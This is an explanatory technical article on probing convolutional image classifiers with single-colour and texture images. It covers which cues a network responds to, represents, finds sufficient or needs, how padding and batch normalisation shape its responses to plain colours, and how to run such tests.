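# Single-colour and texture images as tests of which features a convolutional network relies on

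## The question these images are meant to answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Suppose a classifier learned the class "ship" from photographs in which nearly every ship sits on blue water. It labels new photographs of ships correctly, but its test score doesn't show whether it relies on hulls and masts, the water, or both. To investigate, a tester can fill a picture with one shade of blue and see which label the classifier gives it. If the label is "ship", the classifier may be responding to the colour of water, but it may also have learned to recognise hulls and masts.

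The blue picture is a probe input, an image used to learn about a trained network rather than to get the image classified. Probe inputs that hold one colour, or a texture without any object outline, are easy to make and easy to misinterpret. Whether "ship" is an informative answer depends on what the tester wanted to know, and testers often confuse four different questions.

Some classifiers do recognise boats by the water around them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a convolutional neural network with a Fisher-vector model, an older design without convolutional layers, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes. The two had similar scores for "boat" (average precision of 77% for the convolutional network and 71% for the Fisher-vector model). The researchers then computed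 heatmaps that give each pixel a share of the output score. These located the Fisher-vector model's evidence for "boat" in the water at the bottom of the picture and the convolutional network's in the outline of the boat. Given a shipwreck on land, the Fisher-vector model output "aeroplane", while the convolutional network still drew positive evidence from the wreck's outline. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives a sailing boat on a trailer as an everyday example of the same failure.

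### From picture to label

A convolutional neural network (CNN) receives a picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over them. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, and one layer's feature maps are the next layer's channels. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) uses VGG-19, a network whose filters cover 3×3 positions across all channels and whose pooling layers keep the largest value in each 2×2 block. After 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers, each number in the last maps depends on a large part of the picture. If the picture is a single colour, a filter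 that responds only to edges returns zero away from the borders, and any other filter returns the same value almost everywhere.

The end of the network turns the last feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. Softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With ten classes, a logit of 2 for "ship" and 0 for the other nine gives "ship" a probability of 0.45. Logits of 12 for "ship" and 10 for the others give the same probability, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities always sum to one, so a standard classifier cannot output "none of these". A blue picture therefore gets a label whatever the network has learned, and that label may be the default class, the one the network tends to predict when an image gives little evidence for any class.

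Most of the published tests use networks trained on one of two collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Quantum machine learning for image classification* (2023) describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that include "ship". The usual version of ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, many of them narrow ("tabby cat", "Indian elephant").

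A network's test photographs normally resemble its training photographs, which makes them in-distribution. An image unlike anything in the training set is out-of-distribution. A plain blue picture is out-of-distribution because it has no edges, and often because of its colour too. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) found that the average colours of CIFAR-10 images are mostly muted greys, browns and dark blues. A bright, saturated blue is far from all of these, even if many of the training photographs contain some sea.

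### Cues, features and textures

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes cues from features. A cue is anything in an image, such as colour, texture or shape, that could indicate the class. A feature is a pattern that the network has learned to respond to. Blue in a picture is a cue, for example, and the network has a feature for it if one of its filters responds to blue. A photograph may contain a cue for which the network has no feature, and a single feature may combine several cues, such as blue where it meets a horizontal edge.

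In a single-colour image every pixel has the same colour, so colour is the only cue left. The tester can choose the colour freely or take it from a photograph. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, replaced every pixel of a test photograph with the mean of all its pixels. Unlike an image in a freely chosen colour, the averaged image keeps the photograph's label, so a tester can score the network's answers as right or wrong.

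Texture is harder to pin down. Gatys and colleagues treat textures as stationary by definition, and Geirhos and colleagues likewise define a texture as an image, or a region of one, with spatially stationary statistics. Stationary here means that the local statistics are the same everywhere: cut a large enough window out of a picture of gravel, and the mix of colours, edges and spacings inside it is much the same wherever the window falls. The picture as a whole then has no object outline. Small shapes may remain. One bottle on a table is an object, but a picture packed with bottles side by side counts as a texture under this definition, and Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures for man-made classes. If a network labels that picture "bottle", the outline of a single bottle may have been enough. (A single-colour image also meets the definition, trivially.)

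Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define texture differently, by repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail. They count the contours of object parts as shape, so by their definitions the field of bottles contains a good deal of shape. Part of the dispute over whether CNNs favour texture comes from this difference, and anyone who reports a texture test needs to say which definition the images follow.

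### Four questions about one cue

Suppose the cue is the colour blue and the class is "ship". A tester might ask whether the network responds to blue, whether its hidden layers represent blue, whether blue alone is enough to produce the answer "ship", or whether blue is necessary for correct answers on ordinary photographs of ships.

Response is the weakest of these. A network responds to a cue if its output changes when the cue changes. A single blue image labelled "ship" cannot show this, because a network whose default class is "ship" would give red and grey images the same label. The tester has to compare the logits for blue with those for other colours.

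Representation concerns the layers between input and output. To study it, researchers usually record a hidden layer's activations for many images and train a separate, simple classifier to recover some property from those activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, call these classifiers "probes" and compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The name can cause confusion here because a probe input is an image given to the network, not a classifier trained on its activations.

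A linear probe can recover a property that the network doesn't use to compute its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden units, which compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output layer gives these units the weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe for $i+j$ on the first unit would score perfectly, but deleting that unit would leave every output unchanged.

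Trained image networks show the same gap. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) could extract more information about shape from the later layers of an ImageNet-trained CNN than its classifications reflected. Carletti and colleagues hardened CIFAR-10 networks against small adversarial changes to their input, then froze everything except the final linear layer and retrained that layer on ordinary photographs. For the most heavily hardened network, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 46.5% to 56.5%, so the frozen layers already held information that the original final layer had not used. Probes can also miss information that a network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Swapping certain middle-layer activations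 flipped the network's answer to a counting task, although linear probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) object in *Shape or Texture* that tests on the final output alone miss what the hidden layers contain. This objection applies to probe inputs when the output stays the same, because a hidden layer may still encode colour even if replacing red with blue leaves the logits unchanged. If the logits do change, the difference between the two colours must have passed through every layer on the way.

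A cue is sufficient if it still produces the class answer when the other evidence for the class is gone. Texture has been sufficient in some tests. In the test by Geirhos and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave a patch of elephant skin a probability of 81.4% for "Indian elephant". *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) reports more than 25,000 texture images that models classified as objects with over 96% confidence.

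These results concern particular trained networks. Separate work tests whether some classifier could do well with texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9×9 pixels, too small to show most object outlines, reached 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 (both figures count an answer as correct if the true class is among the top five). The photographs therefore contain a great deal of local information, which an unrestricted network may or may not use.

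Sufficiency also depends on what fills the rest of the picture. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a part of the input as sufficient if the average prediction stays within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the original when that part is held fixed and the rest is drawn from a stated reference distribution. A plain blue image tests only the case where the rest is also blue. Adding other content can change the label. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a fragment of a photograph was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt (eft)". A network that labels a pure blue image "ship" might therefore stop doing so if a gull were added in the corner.

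A test of necessity removes the cue from an ordinary photograph. According to *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024), a model's decision changes when a necessary feature is removed or a sufficient one is introduced. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity as the fraction of attempts in which changing only that property changes the output. Reliance applies the same idea to a whole test set, as the degree to which correct classification of ordinary images depends on the cue. Burgert and colleagues measure it as the accuracy a network loses when they suppress the cue, for instance by converting photographs to greyscale. They add that when cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, without needing it in normal use.

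### What a probe input can settle

Four imaginary classifiers, each with a simple rule for "ship", make the relation between sufficiency and necessity easy to see.

| Rule for "ship" | Plain blue image | Ship on blue water | Ship on a grey trailer | Blue is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | ship | ship | other | sufficient and necessary |
| blue or a hull | ship | ship | ship | sufficient only |
| blue and a hull | other | ship | other | necessary only |
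| a hull | other | ship | ship | neither |

All four classifiers correctly label the ordinary test image, a ship on blue water. The plain blue image identifies the two for which blue is sufficient, but it can't distinguish between them, although one fails on every ship out of water and the other on none. A negative result can also mislead. The classifier that requires both blue and a hull labels the plain blue image "other", so a tester might wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on the background, even though it fails every time the ship is on the trailer. Only the trailer photograph, which keeps the ship and removes the blue, tests whether blue is necessary.

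Real networks add up graded evidence and seldom follow rules this simple, but the same logic applies. A probe input can test response and sufficiency directly, provided the tester compares it with other probe inputs. It also supports the one-way inference above about representation, but it provides no evidence about necessity.

Some tests on natural photographs also fail to remove the cue. Hoak and colleagues present their study as a test of whether textures are necessary, and found accuracy gaps of up to 66% between photographs with the dominant texture of their class and photographs with other textures. However, they inferred each photograph's texture from the network's own output. Misclassification alone therefore makes a photograph more likely to be grouped with those that have the "wrong" texture, so the gap probably overstates how much the network depends on the right texture.

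A network can respond to a feature without mainly relying on it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues found with one convolutional network. Its designers had padded photographs to a square by repeating the border pixels, which gave many aeroplane pictures smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. The network learned to use the bands as evidence for "aeroplane". When Lapuschkin and colleagues padded pictures of other things with a constant sky-like colour, the aeroplane score rose. Yet they judged that the network did not mainly depend on the bands to recognise aeroplanes, since most of its evidence came from the aeroplanes themselves. They based this judgement on heatmaps of real photographs, and a sky-blue probe image could not have supported it.

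## What a single-colour image does inside a convolutional network

A plain sky-blue image consists of three numbers, one per colour channel, repeated at every pixel. This uniformity lets a tester calculate much of a network's response by hand. The calculation is exact away from the borders but fails near them, because most networks pad the image with zeros. In deeper layers, the effect of this padding can reach the centre.

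### Away from the borders

Call the three colour values $x_R$, $x_G$ and $x_B$. A first-layer filter has a small grid of weights for each channel, its kernel, and a bias, a constant that it adds to the sum. If $w_{c,u,v}$ is the weight for channel $c$ at row $u$ and column $v$, and $b$ is the bias, the filter computes

$$a = b + \sum_c \sum_{u,v} w_{c,u,v}\,x_c = b + \sum_c S_c\,x_c, \qquad S_c = \sum_{u,v} w_{c,u,v}$$

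The colour value $x_c$ is the same at every position under the kernel, so it factors out of the sum over positions. The kernel's weights therefore affect the result only through their total in each channel, $S_c$. In vertical-edge and horizontal-edge detectors, the positive and negative weights cancel, so each detector returns only its bias on any plain colour.

For a filter to return only its bias on any single-colour image, its weights have to sum to zero within each channel. Suppose a filter's weights total −1 for red, −1 for green and 2 for blue, and its bias is 0.1. The weights sum to zero overall, so the filter returns only the bias on mid-grey (0.5 in every channel). But it returns 1.3 on a blue of (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) and −0.6 on a red of (0.9, 0.2, 0.2). The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative totals to zero, then turns the −0.6 into 0.

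Now suppose that the network adds no padding around its maps. Every first-layer map then holds a single number repeated everywhere, so the second layer receives another "single-colour image", with perhaps 64 channels instead of three, and the same formula applies. Pooling changes nothing, since the maximum or the mean of equal numbers is that number. The skip connections of a ResNet, which add a block's input to its output, merely add constants to constants. For a network without skip connections the whole calculation shrinks to

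$$h_1 = \max(0,\; S_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_\ell = \max(0,\; S_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell), \qquad z = V h_L + d$$

where $x$ is the vector of three colour values, the matrix $S_\ell$ holds the kernel totals of layer $\ell$, $V$ and $d$ belong to the final layer, and $z$ is the vector of logits. This is a piecewise-linear function of three numbers. As long as a change of colour doesn't switch any filter on or off, each logit is a weighted sum of red, green and blue plus a constant. When some filter crosses zero, the weights of that sum change. Two classes tie along flat surfaces, so the labels divide the cube of possible colours into flat-sided regions.

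A plain colour therefore tests only the kernel totals. Shuffling the weights inside every kernel of a trained network, while keeping each weight in its channel, would destroy the network's edge and shape detectors, and with them most of its ability to recognise photographs. It would not change the network's logits for any plain colour.

Within one linear piece, the logits are $z = Ax + c$, where the vector $c$ comes from the biases and doesn't depend on the colour. If $c$ is much larger for one class than for the others, the network predicts that class for many colours, which is one way a default class can arise. Subtracting the logits for red from the logits for blue removes $c$ if both colours lie in the same piece. If they lie in different pieces, part of the constant remains.

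### Batch normalisation and silent filters

Many networks, ResNets among them, rescale each filter's output before the ReLU. This step, batch normalisation, computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the filter's output, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. When it classifies new images, it uses averages stored during training, so the step only multiplies by one constant and adds another, and the piecewise-linear account still holds.

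Batch normalisation turns a filter's output of $a = 0$ on a plain colour into $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$, the standard deviation is 1 and $\epsilon$ is negligible. If the filter's average output on training photographs was 2, the 0 becomes −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. Some deeper filters have negative weights on the maps of edge detectors, and the edges in ordinary photographs might bring such a filter's average output down to −2. A plain colour has no edges, so the filter returns 0, and batch normalisation turns this into 2, which is two standard deviations above the filter's average.

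The absence of texture can reach later layers as a strong positive signal. A network that labels a plain blue image "aeroplane" may have responded to its smoothness, since skies are smooth as well as blue. A plain grey image is just as smooth, so comparing the network's outputs for the two images shows how much the colour adds.

Results are worse if the network is left in training mode, because batch normalisation then uses the mean and standard deviation of the test batch. If the batch contains only copies of one plain colour and there is no padding, every filter's output equals its batch mean. The normalised value is then zero, so each filter passes on only $\beta$, and a red batch and a blue batch produce identical logits. With padding, the only variation in the batch comes from the borders, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies that variation.

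### The frame of zeros

A 3×3 kernel needs neighbours on every side, so each convolution would remove a row or column from each edge of the feature map. Most networks keep the size constant by first adding a border of zeros. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) describe this zero padding in *Mind the Pad* as by far the most widely used method.

A 3×3 kernel with the columns (−1, 0, 1) is a simple detector of vertical edges. Suppose it is applied to a one-channel image with the value 0.5 everywhere. In the interior, the left column contributes −1.5 and the right column 1.5, so the output is 0. At the left edge, the column of −1s lies over the zero padding and contributes nothing, so the output is 1.5. At the right edge it is −1.5. In the corners, one row of the kernel also lies over the padding, so the outputs are 1 on the left and −1 on the right. A vertical boundary inside a photograph,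 with black on the left and mid-grey on the right, would also give 1.5.

Networks rarely receive raw colour values, however. The usual preparation subtracts the training set's mean from each channel and divides by its standard deviation, so that zero stands for the mean colour of the dataset. The network adds its padding afterwards, which gives the frame the mean colour too. For a channel with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the same kernel with no bias gives these values along the middle of the picture:

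| Field | Value after normalisation | Left edge | Interior | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black (0) | −1.8 | −5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| dataset mean (0.45) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| white (1) | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0 | −6.6 |

After the ReLU, this filter marks the right edge of a black field and the left edge of a white one. Only a field of the mean colour shows no border in the first layer. The first layer processes any other plain image as a large rectangle on a background of the mean colour, so the image has an outline even though it was meant to have none. The outline is stronger the more the colour differs from the mean, and a saturated blue differs a good deal.

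Even the mean colour keeps this advantage for only one layer. The first layer's biases usually turn its zeros into other numbers, and the second layer then pads the resulting maps with zeros. Alsallakh and colleagues observed this in a traffic-light detector built on MobileNet-v1, a small CNN. They gave it an input of zeros and averaged each layer's maps over all filters. The first average map was constant. The second was constant except for a border one position wide, lower on the left and higher on the other three sides. The border thickened from layer to layer, and lines began to move inwards at the eighth ReLU.

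These lines lowered the detector's score for "traffic light" along a band near the top of the picture, where a clearly visible traffic light scored 7%. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the scene up or down, the score became high again. An image classifier combines all locations instead of scoring each one separately as a detector does, so its label may depend less on such a band, though the border is the only spatial structure in a plain-colour image.

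Each further 3×3 convolution extends the area the border can affect by one position inwards, and each pooling step halves the map's width and height. In VGG-19 with a 224×224 picture, the affected strip on each side is 2 positions out of 224 after the first block of convolutions, 3 out of 112 after the second, 6 out of 56 after the third and 7 out of 28 after the fourth. After the third convolution of the last block it is 7 out of 14, so no unaffected position remains. With the 32×32 pictures of CIFAR-10, this happens after six convolutions. These counts don't measure how large the effect is. Some of it certainly survives to the end, since a ResNet averages a final map of 7×7 positions for a 224×224 picture, and 24 of those 49 positions lie on the outermost ring.

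The effect is often lopsided as well. ResNet and MobileNet shrink their maps with convolutions that move two positions at a time. Alsallakh and colleagues show that, for a 224×224 picture, these convolutions use the zeros at the top and left but not those at the bottom and right. Filters trained this way became visibly asymmetric. Training with 225×225 pictures, which makes the padding even, largely restored the symmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. VGG networks avoid the problem because they shrink their maps with unpadded 2×2 pooling.

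Mirror padding fills the border around a feature map with copies of the nearest values in the map, so a constant input stays constant through every layer. When Alsallakh and colleagues switched the detector to mirror padding, it found traffic lights in the band where it had previously missed them. For a classifier, a tester can estimate the border's contribution by comparing the logits for a plain colour under zero and mirror padding. The estimate is rough because the network learned its weights with zero padding.

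Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much spatial structure a single-colour image acquires inside a network. They froze a VGG-16 and a ResNet-152 trained to classify ImageNet, then trained a single unpadded 3×3 convolution to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the frozen feature maps. They trained it on natural photographs, but the test images included entirely black and entirely white ones. With ResNet-152 features, the rank correlation between predicted and true position was 0.987 on black and 0.994 on white (1 would be a perfect ordering). With VGG-16 features, it was 0.751 and 0.873. The same convolution applied directly to the black and white images scored zero, because an unpadded filter returns the same value everywhere on a single-colour image.

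In VGG-16, features from deeper blocks gave better predictions. On natural photographs the correlation rose from 0.101 with the first block alone to 0.657 with the fifth, which fits a border effect that spreads inwards with depth. Removing the padding without changing the trained weights lowered the correlation for all blocks together from 0.742 to 0.381. *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a larger follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), makes the stronger claim that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it. An image with uniform pixels therefore produces features that are far from uniform in the later layers of an ordinary network, and its logits mix the effects of the colour and the border.

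### Tuning curves for hidden units

A tester can also record activations in the hidden layers while changing the image's colour. Plotting one unit's activation against hue gives a tuning curve, a kind of plot that physiologists developed for nerve cells. A unit here is one filter, with its activation map averaged into a single number if necessary. In 2017, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk measured tuning curves for VGG-19 in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, using 100 plain images that covered the hue circle at full saturation and brightness.

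They first selected units that were sensitive to colour in photographs. They subtracted each unit's mean activation on greyscale versions of the photographs from its mean on the colour originals, and kept the unit if the difference exceeded two standard deviations of the differences in its layer. About 7.1% of the units in each layer passed. That figure depends heavily on the threshold, since about 4.6% would pass in any layer if the differences were normally distributed, however much colour mattered there. Averaging can also hide colour-sensitive units, because a unit whose activation rises for red photographs and falls equally for green ones shows no mean difference.

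Most of the selected units had one or two peaks on the hue circle. A few responded to almost every hue except one. A unit in the last convolutional layer responded to plain yellow, and the photographs that activated it most strongly all showed yellow buses. Such a unit could raise the logit for "bus" on a plain yellow image. Other units had passed the test on photographs but did not respond to any plain colour, presumably because the images lacked shape and texture, as Engilberge and colleagues suggest.

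The choice of colours affects these curves. At full saturation and brightness, the hue circle runs along the edges of the RGB cube, from red (1, 0, 0) through yellow (1, 1, 0) to green (0, 1, 0), then through cyan, blue and magenta back to red. A filter whose weights sum to 1 in each channel is not selective for hue, but its response is 1 to red, green and blue and 2 to yellow, cyan and magenta. Its tuning curve therefore has three peaks, all caused by brightness. By the formula for plain colours, a first-layer filter's response changes linearly along each edge of the cube, so its maximum is at a corner, or along a whole edge if the response there is constant. A single peak between corners, such as at orange, requires at least two layers.

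Harris, Mihai and Hare found this pattern in a much larger set of 2,490 networks, which they trained in nine settings for *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020). The main setting used CIFAR-10 and Retina-Net, a small CNN whose second layer is a bottleneck of 1 to 32 filters. In networks with random weights, units responded most and least to the hues at the corners of the cube. After training, some units peaked at orange-red or cyan-blue instead. The orange-red peak came from the colours of the training images, because it moved by 90°, to green, when Harris and colleagues rotated all hues in those images by 90°.

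### Opponent units and plain fields

Harris and colleagues tested which units were opponent, a term from physiology for a cell that one stimulus excites and another inhibits. They used each unit's response to a black image, a matrix of zeros, as the baseline. To test colour, they presented every whole-degree hue at a saturation of 1.0 and a lightness of 0.5. These are the same fully saturated colours that Engilberge and colleagues used, in finer steps. To test spatial structure, they presented greyscale gratings, which are smooth stripes, at a range of angles, widths and offsets. They classed a unit as colour opponent if some hue raised its response above the baseline and another lowered it below, as non-opponent if its response changed in only one direction, and as unresponsive if its response never changed.

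They set no minimum size for a response because each unit has its own scale, so a tiny dip below the baseline counts as much as a large one. Since the ReLU's output can't fall below zero, only a unit that responds positively to black can qualify as opponent. A first-layer filter with a positive red total, an equally negative green total and no bias would return zero for both black and green, so it would count as non-opponent even though it weighs red against green.

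With a narrow bottleneck, nearly all units in the bottleneck layer were colour opponent, and most were also spatially opponent. Units in the next layer were mostly non-opponent. Harris and colleagues conclude that training creates opponent units, because networks with random weights had none. If the biases in those networks started at zero, this result would follow from the definition of an opponent unit alone, since every unit would return zero for black. A more convincing control put the three colour channels of the training images in random order, so that no colour consistently went with any class. Most colour-opponent units then disappeared, while spatially opponent ones remained. Networks trained on house numbers, where colour does little to identify the digit, also had fewer colour-opponent units than those trained on CIFAR-10.

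Narrow bottlenecks also produced more opponent units in networks trained on ImageNet, but the effect faded quickly as the bottleneck widened, and those networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy. The paper speculates that opponent units might help a network to generalise. Harris (2022), in *Human Processes in Artificial Vision*, later found that a higher share of opponent units alone did not consistently improve resistance to adversarial attacks.

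Double-opponent units are hard to detect with plain images. In physiology, a double-opponent cell responds strongly to colour patterns but weakly or not at all to a field of one colour. A filter can behave the same way because its response to a plain colour depends on the total of its weights in each channel. Suppose the centre of a 3×3 kernel has a weight of 8 for red and −8 for green, and each of the eight surrounding positions has −1 for red and 1 for green. Both channels sum to zero, so the filter returns only its bias for every plain colour. For a red dot on green, the centre and surround each contribute 8, giving a response of 16. If the surround weights are weakened to −0.75 and 0.75, the channels sum to 2 and −2, and the filter returns 2 for a red field and 14 for the red dot on green. With no surround, the filter would be single-opponent and return 8 for the red field.

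Harris and colleagues cite the physiological definition but use a different one, calling a unit double-opponent if it is both colour opponent and spatially opponent. Because they tested colour opponency with hue alone, a unit with perfectly balanced totals, which fits the physiological definition most strictly, would fail the colour test and not be counted. Nearly balanced units pass because even the smallest response is enough, so the high counts in their bottleneck layers don't mean that plain colours activate these units strongly.

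So even if the logits barely change between plain red and plain green images, the network may still have many units that respond to red next to green, as in a ripe apple among leaves, but not to either colour alone. The silent units in VGG-19 may be of this kind, although Engilberge and colleagues did not test them with colour patterns.

### Colour categories in a frozen network

Testing with small coloured shapes avoids this problem, because every shape has a coloured edge. De Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, used printed words to test whether a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet represents hue as a continuous range or in categories. In a categorical representation, hues within a category are represented more similarly than hues on either side of a border.

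The researchers replaced the network's output layer, which had 1,000 object classes, with a new one of four to nine classes and froze the rest of the network. Each training image showed the word "color" at a random position on mid-grey, in a hue from the narrow band assigned to its class. They then tested the network with hues from the whole circle and recorded where the predicted class changed. They repeated this with slightly shifted training bands, training 900 new output layers in total. The borders between classes should move with the bands if the frozen network represented hue continuously, and stay in place if it represented hue in categories.

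The borders between colour categories mostly stayed in place when the bands moved. Across all 900 output layers, they clustered at about seven places on the hue circle, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a wide one for green. De Vries and colleagues measured this stability by comparing pairs of results and recording how far one had to shift along the hue circle to best match the other. The shifts should be small if the borders are stable and vary widely if they move. The distribution of shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the seven categories, and by 48% with that of a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. It differed significantly from both, so the categories exist but their borders are blurred.

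The 74% overlap shows that the borders behave like category borders, but it is not separate evidence for their locations, because the comparison network had learned the categories that the experiment found. Separate evidence came from a search that started with random sets of seven borders and kept those that a new output layer could learn fastest. In twelve runs, the search arrived at nearly the same borders, except for the one between green and turquoise.

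Brightness could also have explained the result, since yellow is brighter than blue on this hue circle. De Vries and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten grey words of random brightness in the background and with a background that varied in brightness. Some borders moved slightly, but the overall pattern remained. It also appeared in deeper ResNets and, with some variation, in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet V2 and DenseNet. VGG-19 was the exception, as its classes did not follow the hue circle in the same way. De Vries and colleagues suggest that its small kernels may favour simple edges over coloured surfaces. Engilberge and colleagues found hue-tuned units in VGG-19, so single units can have tidy tuning curves even where the layer as a whole yields no clear categories.

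These results are evidence about what information the network's activations contain. The new output layer is a probe in Alain and Bengio's sense, and it learned to name colours because it was trained to. The original output layer, which used the same activations to assign labels such as "tabby cat" or "school bus", was not used in the experiment and may give the colour information a large weight, a small one or none.

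De Vries and colleagues infer that colour categories help the network classify objects, because the categories are present in the final layer, from which it makes the classification. In support, they trained the same architecture to separate natural from man-made scenes in ImageNet photographs, and its representation did not divide the hue circle in the same human-like way. The task therefore probably shapes how the network represents colour. Other results from the same work weaken the inference that the network needs the categories to recognise objects. Similar borders were already present in the first stage of the network, and even a network with random weights showed some tendency towards stable borders, though with much noise. Grouping the hues of ImageNet pixels with a standard clustering method also reproduced many of the borders, so part of the pattern may come directly from the colours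 in the photographs.

In a further experiment, they coloured simple drawings of 14 kinds of object, with two kinds in each colour category, and trained a new output layer to name the objects. The new layer used colour to separate objects in different categories and shape to separate the two kinds within a category. Colour did affect the answers, but again through a layer trained on images in which colour predicted the class. Testing whether the original ResNet-18 relies on colour would require its original output layer and photographs with the colour removed.

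On plain fields, the original network's label would change where the two highest of its 1,000 object logits cross. Those logits depend on kernel totals, biases and padding, so the seven borders don't predict these changes either. The network could give two blues from the same category different labels, or give a blue and a green the same label.

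## Running the single-colour test on a classifier

Running a classifier on single-colour images takes minutes. Testers usually make mistakes before the run, when they choose or prepare the colours, or afterwards, when they compare the score with the wrong number.

### Choosing the colours

A grid over the RGB cube samples colours evenly. Nine levels per channel, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, make 729 images. The labels divide the cube into flat-sided regions, so even this coarse grid finds the larger ones. Where two neighbouring colours get different labels, the tester can locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between them. A grid suits open questions, such as which classes a plain colour can produce and how much of the cube the default class occupies. But its colours have no correct label, so the tester can't compute an accuracy, and many are far more saturated than the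 average colour of any photograph.

To test whether a network associates a colour with one class, such as blue with "ship", the tester can use colours typical of that class. If the class's training photographs vary in colour, it is better to cluster them by mean colour and test the centre of each cluster than to test their overall average, because a class that is half blue and half orange averages to grey. The tester also needs to try colours typical of other classes. If the network also labels the blue typical of "aeroplane" as "ship", it is not using colour to tell the two classes apart.

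The third option is to use pixel-averaged images. The tester can measure accuracy on them, and their colours are distributed like the average colours of real photographs. But the mean may be a colour that appears nowhere in the photograph. If half the picture is a tomato of colour (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the rest is leaves of colour (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the mean is (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), which is brown. Even a network that responds strongly to red tomatoes may misclassify this image, so a low score doesn't show that a network ignores the colours of objects.

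A thorough test uses pixel-averaged images for the score and a grid to interpret it.

### Preparing the images

The images need the same preprocessing as the training photographs. In the earlier example, a channel has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the tester forgets to normalise, black enters the network as 0 and white as 1, which are the values that 0.45 and 0.70 would normally produce. The colour cube shrinks to a small block of greyish tones, and the tester may conclude that the network hardly responds to colour. Some published networks normalise their input internally, and a tester who also normalises it beforehand turns mid-grey (0.5) into dark grey (0.2). Running ordinary test photographs through the same code catches both errors, because the accuracy falls short of the published figure.

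The images should have the network's usual input size, since the effect of the padding depends on it. The network must be in evaluation mode so that batch normalisation uses its stored averages. For pixel-averaged images, the mean should cover only the pixels that the network would normally receive as input. A common procedure for ImageNet scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224×224, which discards almost a quarter of a square photograph. Averaging before or after normalisation gives the same result, because normalisation applies the same linear rescaling at every pixel.

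### Recording every logit

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives "bird" a logit of 6 on both a plain grey image and a plain blue one, and gives "ship" a logit of 1 on grey and 4 on blue. From grey to blue, the odds of "ship" against "bird" rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, but the labels don't show this change because both images are labelled "bird". With 1,000 classes, a class can rise hundreds of places in the ranking without becoming the predicted label.

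Recording all logits also lets the tester remove the constant advantage of a default class. If $z_{ic}$ is the logit of class $c$ for colour $i$, the adjusted value is

$$r_{ic} = z_{ic} - \bar z_{i\cdot} - \bar z_{\cdot c} + \bar z_{\cdot\cdot}$$

where $\bar z_{i\cdot}$ is the average over classes for that colour, $\bar z_{\cdot c}$ the average over colours for that class, and $\bar z_{\cdot\cdot}$ the average of everything. Subtracting the first average removes any shift that all classes share, which softmax ignores anyway. Subtracting the second removes whatever a class gains on every colour alike. If "bird" and "ship" were the only classes, the adjusted value for "ship" would be −0.75 on grey and 0.75 on blue.

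With pixel-averaged images, the tester can also measure how often a class gets a higher adjusted value on the mean colour of one of its own photographs than on the mean colour of a photograph from another class. A result of 50% means that the class's score doesn't separate the two. This measure works even if the classifier picks the default class every time.

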